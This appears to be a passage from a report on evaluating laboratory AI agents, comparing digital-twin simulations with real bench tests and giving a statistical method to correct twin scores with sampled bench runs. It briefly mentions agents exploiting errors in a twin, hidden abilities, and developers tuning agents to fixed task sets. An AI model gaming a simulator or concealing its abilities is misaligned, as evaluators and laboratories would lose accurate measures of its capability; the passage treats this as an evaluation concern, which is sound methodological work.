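In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a bench with a robot arm, a balance and a pH meter. One task was to bring a solution to pH 5. With each of the three language models they tried, the agent failed when it chose each action directly and succeeded when it also reasoned about the results between actions. Each pairing of model and method seems to have been run only once. In a separate pouring test with water, sugar solution and olive oil, the robot came within 0.2 grams of the target in 41 of 43 trials. Wang and colleagues also ran their agents in a simulation, but it was a household game that shared no tasks with the bench.

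*APEXA* reports that researchers have also scored agents on an atomic force microscope and on X-ray instruments. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), evaluators tested agents on writing robot scripts, then did a single physical run on a liquid handler. These studies show that agents can operate real instruments, but scores on those instruments alone cannot validate a twin.

### What wrong verdicts cost

For a laboratory that wants to use an agent, a false pass is usually the more expensive error. Suppose a successful unattended run saves a technician two hours. At the example's real pass rate of 62.5%, trusting a pass on the twin is worthwhile only if a failed run costs less than

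$$\frac{0.625 \times 2}{0.375} \approx 3.3\ \text{hours}$$

A failed dye mixture wastes only a few minutes, so the laboratory could let the agent try. Ruining a week-old cell culture far exceeds the acceptable limit. Silent failures are worse than their immediate damage suggests, because a wrong result that looks plausible can enter the database and influence later experiments.

A false fail deprives the laboratory of a useful tool. In the example, the agent was able to do two of the 16 tasks it failed on the twin, and people would go on doing those two by hand. This is annoying but rarely harmful, and the laboratory can correct it later by trying the agent under supervision.

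An evaluator measuring what an agent can do may have the opposite priority. If the result determines how much supervision or security the agent needs, a false fail could leave people unprepared for its abilities. A false fail may come from a flaw in the twin, like the wrongly sized table in MATTERIX, or from a rule that rejects a workable move, as VERID's limit on eight tips may have done. It may also come from bad luck in a single attempt. An agent that succeeds at a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The evaluator should therefore repeat failed tasks and check some of them in a real laboratory.

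False passes also mislead evaluators, because they make an agent look more capable than it is and could lead to unnecessary restrictions. For example, Gao and colleagues' experiments showed that a high score on a twin that executes every command perfectly is no evidence that the agent can handle equipment.

### The case for twins and the case for the bench

Twins make hundreds of tests affordable and allow exactly controlled comparisons like those in ChemWorld. An agent that tries to start a centrifuge with an unbalanced rotor on a twin does no damage.

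A twin is better at revealing weaknesses than at proving reliability. If an agent makes a dangerous move on the twin, the evaluator can check that specific action on the bench with water and low speed limits. Li and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found unsafe robot behaviour in a learned simulation and then reproduced it on the real machine. A successful run gives the evaluator nothing specific to check, because nobody knows which of the faults missing from the twin would have made the agent fail.

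The main argument for bench tests is that they include even the faults nobody has thought of. An agent also can't score well on them because of an error in the twin's equations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a related problem outside the laboratory. It compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users were more cooperative and offered more information at the start. The paper concluded that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

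Bench results, however, are usually few, and they describe one laboratory during one period. An agent that passes on a newly serviced robot in Toronto may fail on an older one elsewhere. Any claim about real performance needs some bench tests, but a small set of bench runs without a twin leaves most possible conditions untested.

### Checking a sample of tasks on the bench

A mixed test runs every task on the twin and a random sample of the tasks on the bench as well. The sample shows how far the twin's scores are off, and the evaluator uses it to correct the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method of this kind for robots. If $f_i$ is 1 for a pass on the twin and 0 for a fail, and $Y_i$ is the same for the bench, the estimated real pass rate is

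$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked } n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the pass rate on the twin over all $N$ tasks. The second is the average correction from the $n$ tasks the agent also attempted on the bench.

Suppose an agent passes 220 of 400 tasks (55%) on the twin, and the 40 tasks in the earlier table are a random sample of those 400. In that sample, the bench pass rate was 17.5 points lower than the twin's, so the corrected estimate is 55 − 17.5 = 37.5%. Reporting only the twin's score would overstate the agent's pass rate by almost half.

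The correction removes the bias, but here the corrected estimate is no more precise than one from the 40 bench results alone. Both have a standard error of about 7.8 points. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer real trials in some experiments, but they gained nothing when the simulator predicted the real outcomes poorly.

The evaluator can get more from the same data by treating passes and fails on the twin separately. In the sample, 62.5% of the passes on the twin were real, and 12.5% of the tasks that the agent failed on the twin succeeded on the bench. Applying these rates to all 400 tasks gives

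$$\frac{220 \times 0.625 + 180 \times 0.125}{400} = 40\%$$

with a standard error of about 6.7 points. The improvement is worth roughly a dozen extra bench runs. That is useful but modest, considering that the agent had to complete 400 tasks on the twin to get it.

This method also lets the evaluator concentrate bench runs where errors would do the most harm. A laboratory deciding whether to use the agent can check more of the passes, and an evaluator worried about hidden ability can check more of the fails. Evaluators must still choose tasks at random within each group. If they check only the tasks that look suspicious, or only those that are easy to set up, the correction will not apply to the rest.

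An average can still hide a dangerous weakness, so any task that could damage equipment should get its own supervised bench test, regardless of the sample results. The remaining bench runs should cover full protocols, because testing steps separately would miss how small failures accumulate.

The correction applies to one agent on one version of the twin. A new agent may make different mistakes or exploit an error in the twin that the old agent never encountered, so it also needs to be tested on a sample of tasks in the real laboratory. The evaluator can keep a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, but should add new tasks each time in case developers have tuned their agents to the old set.
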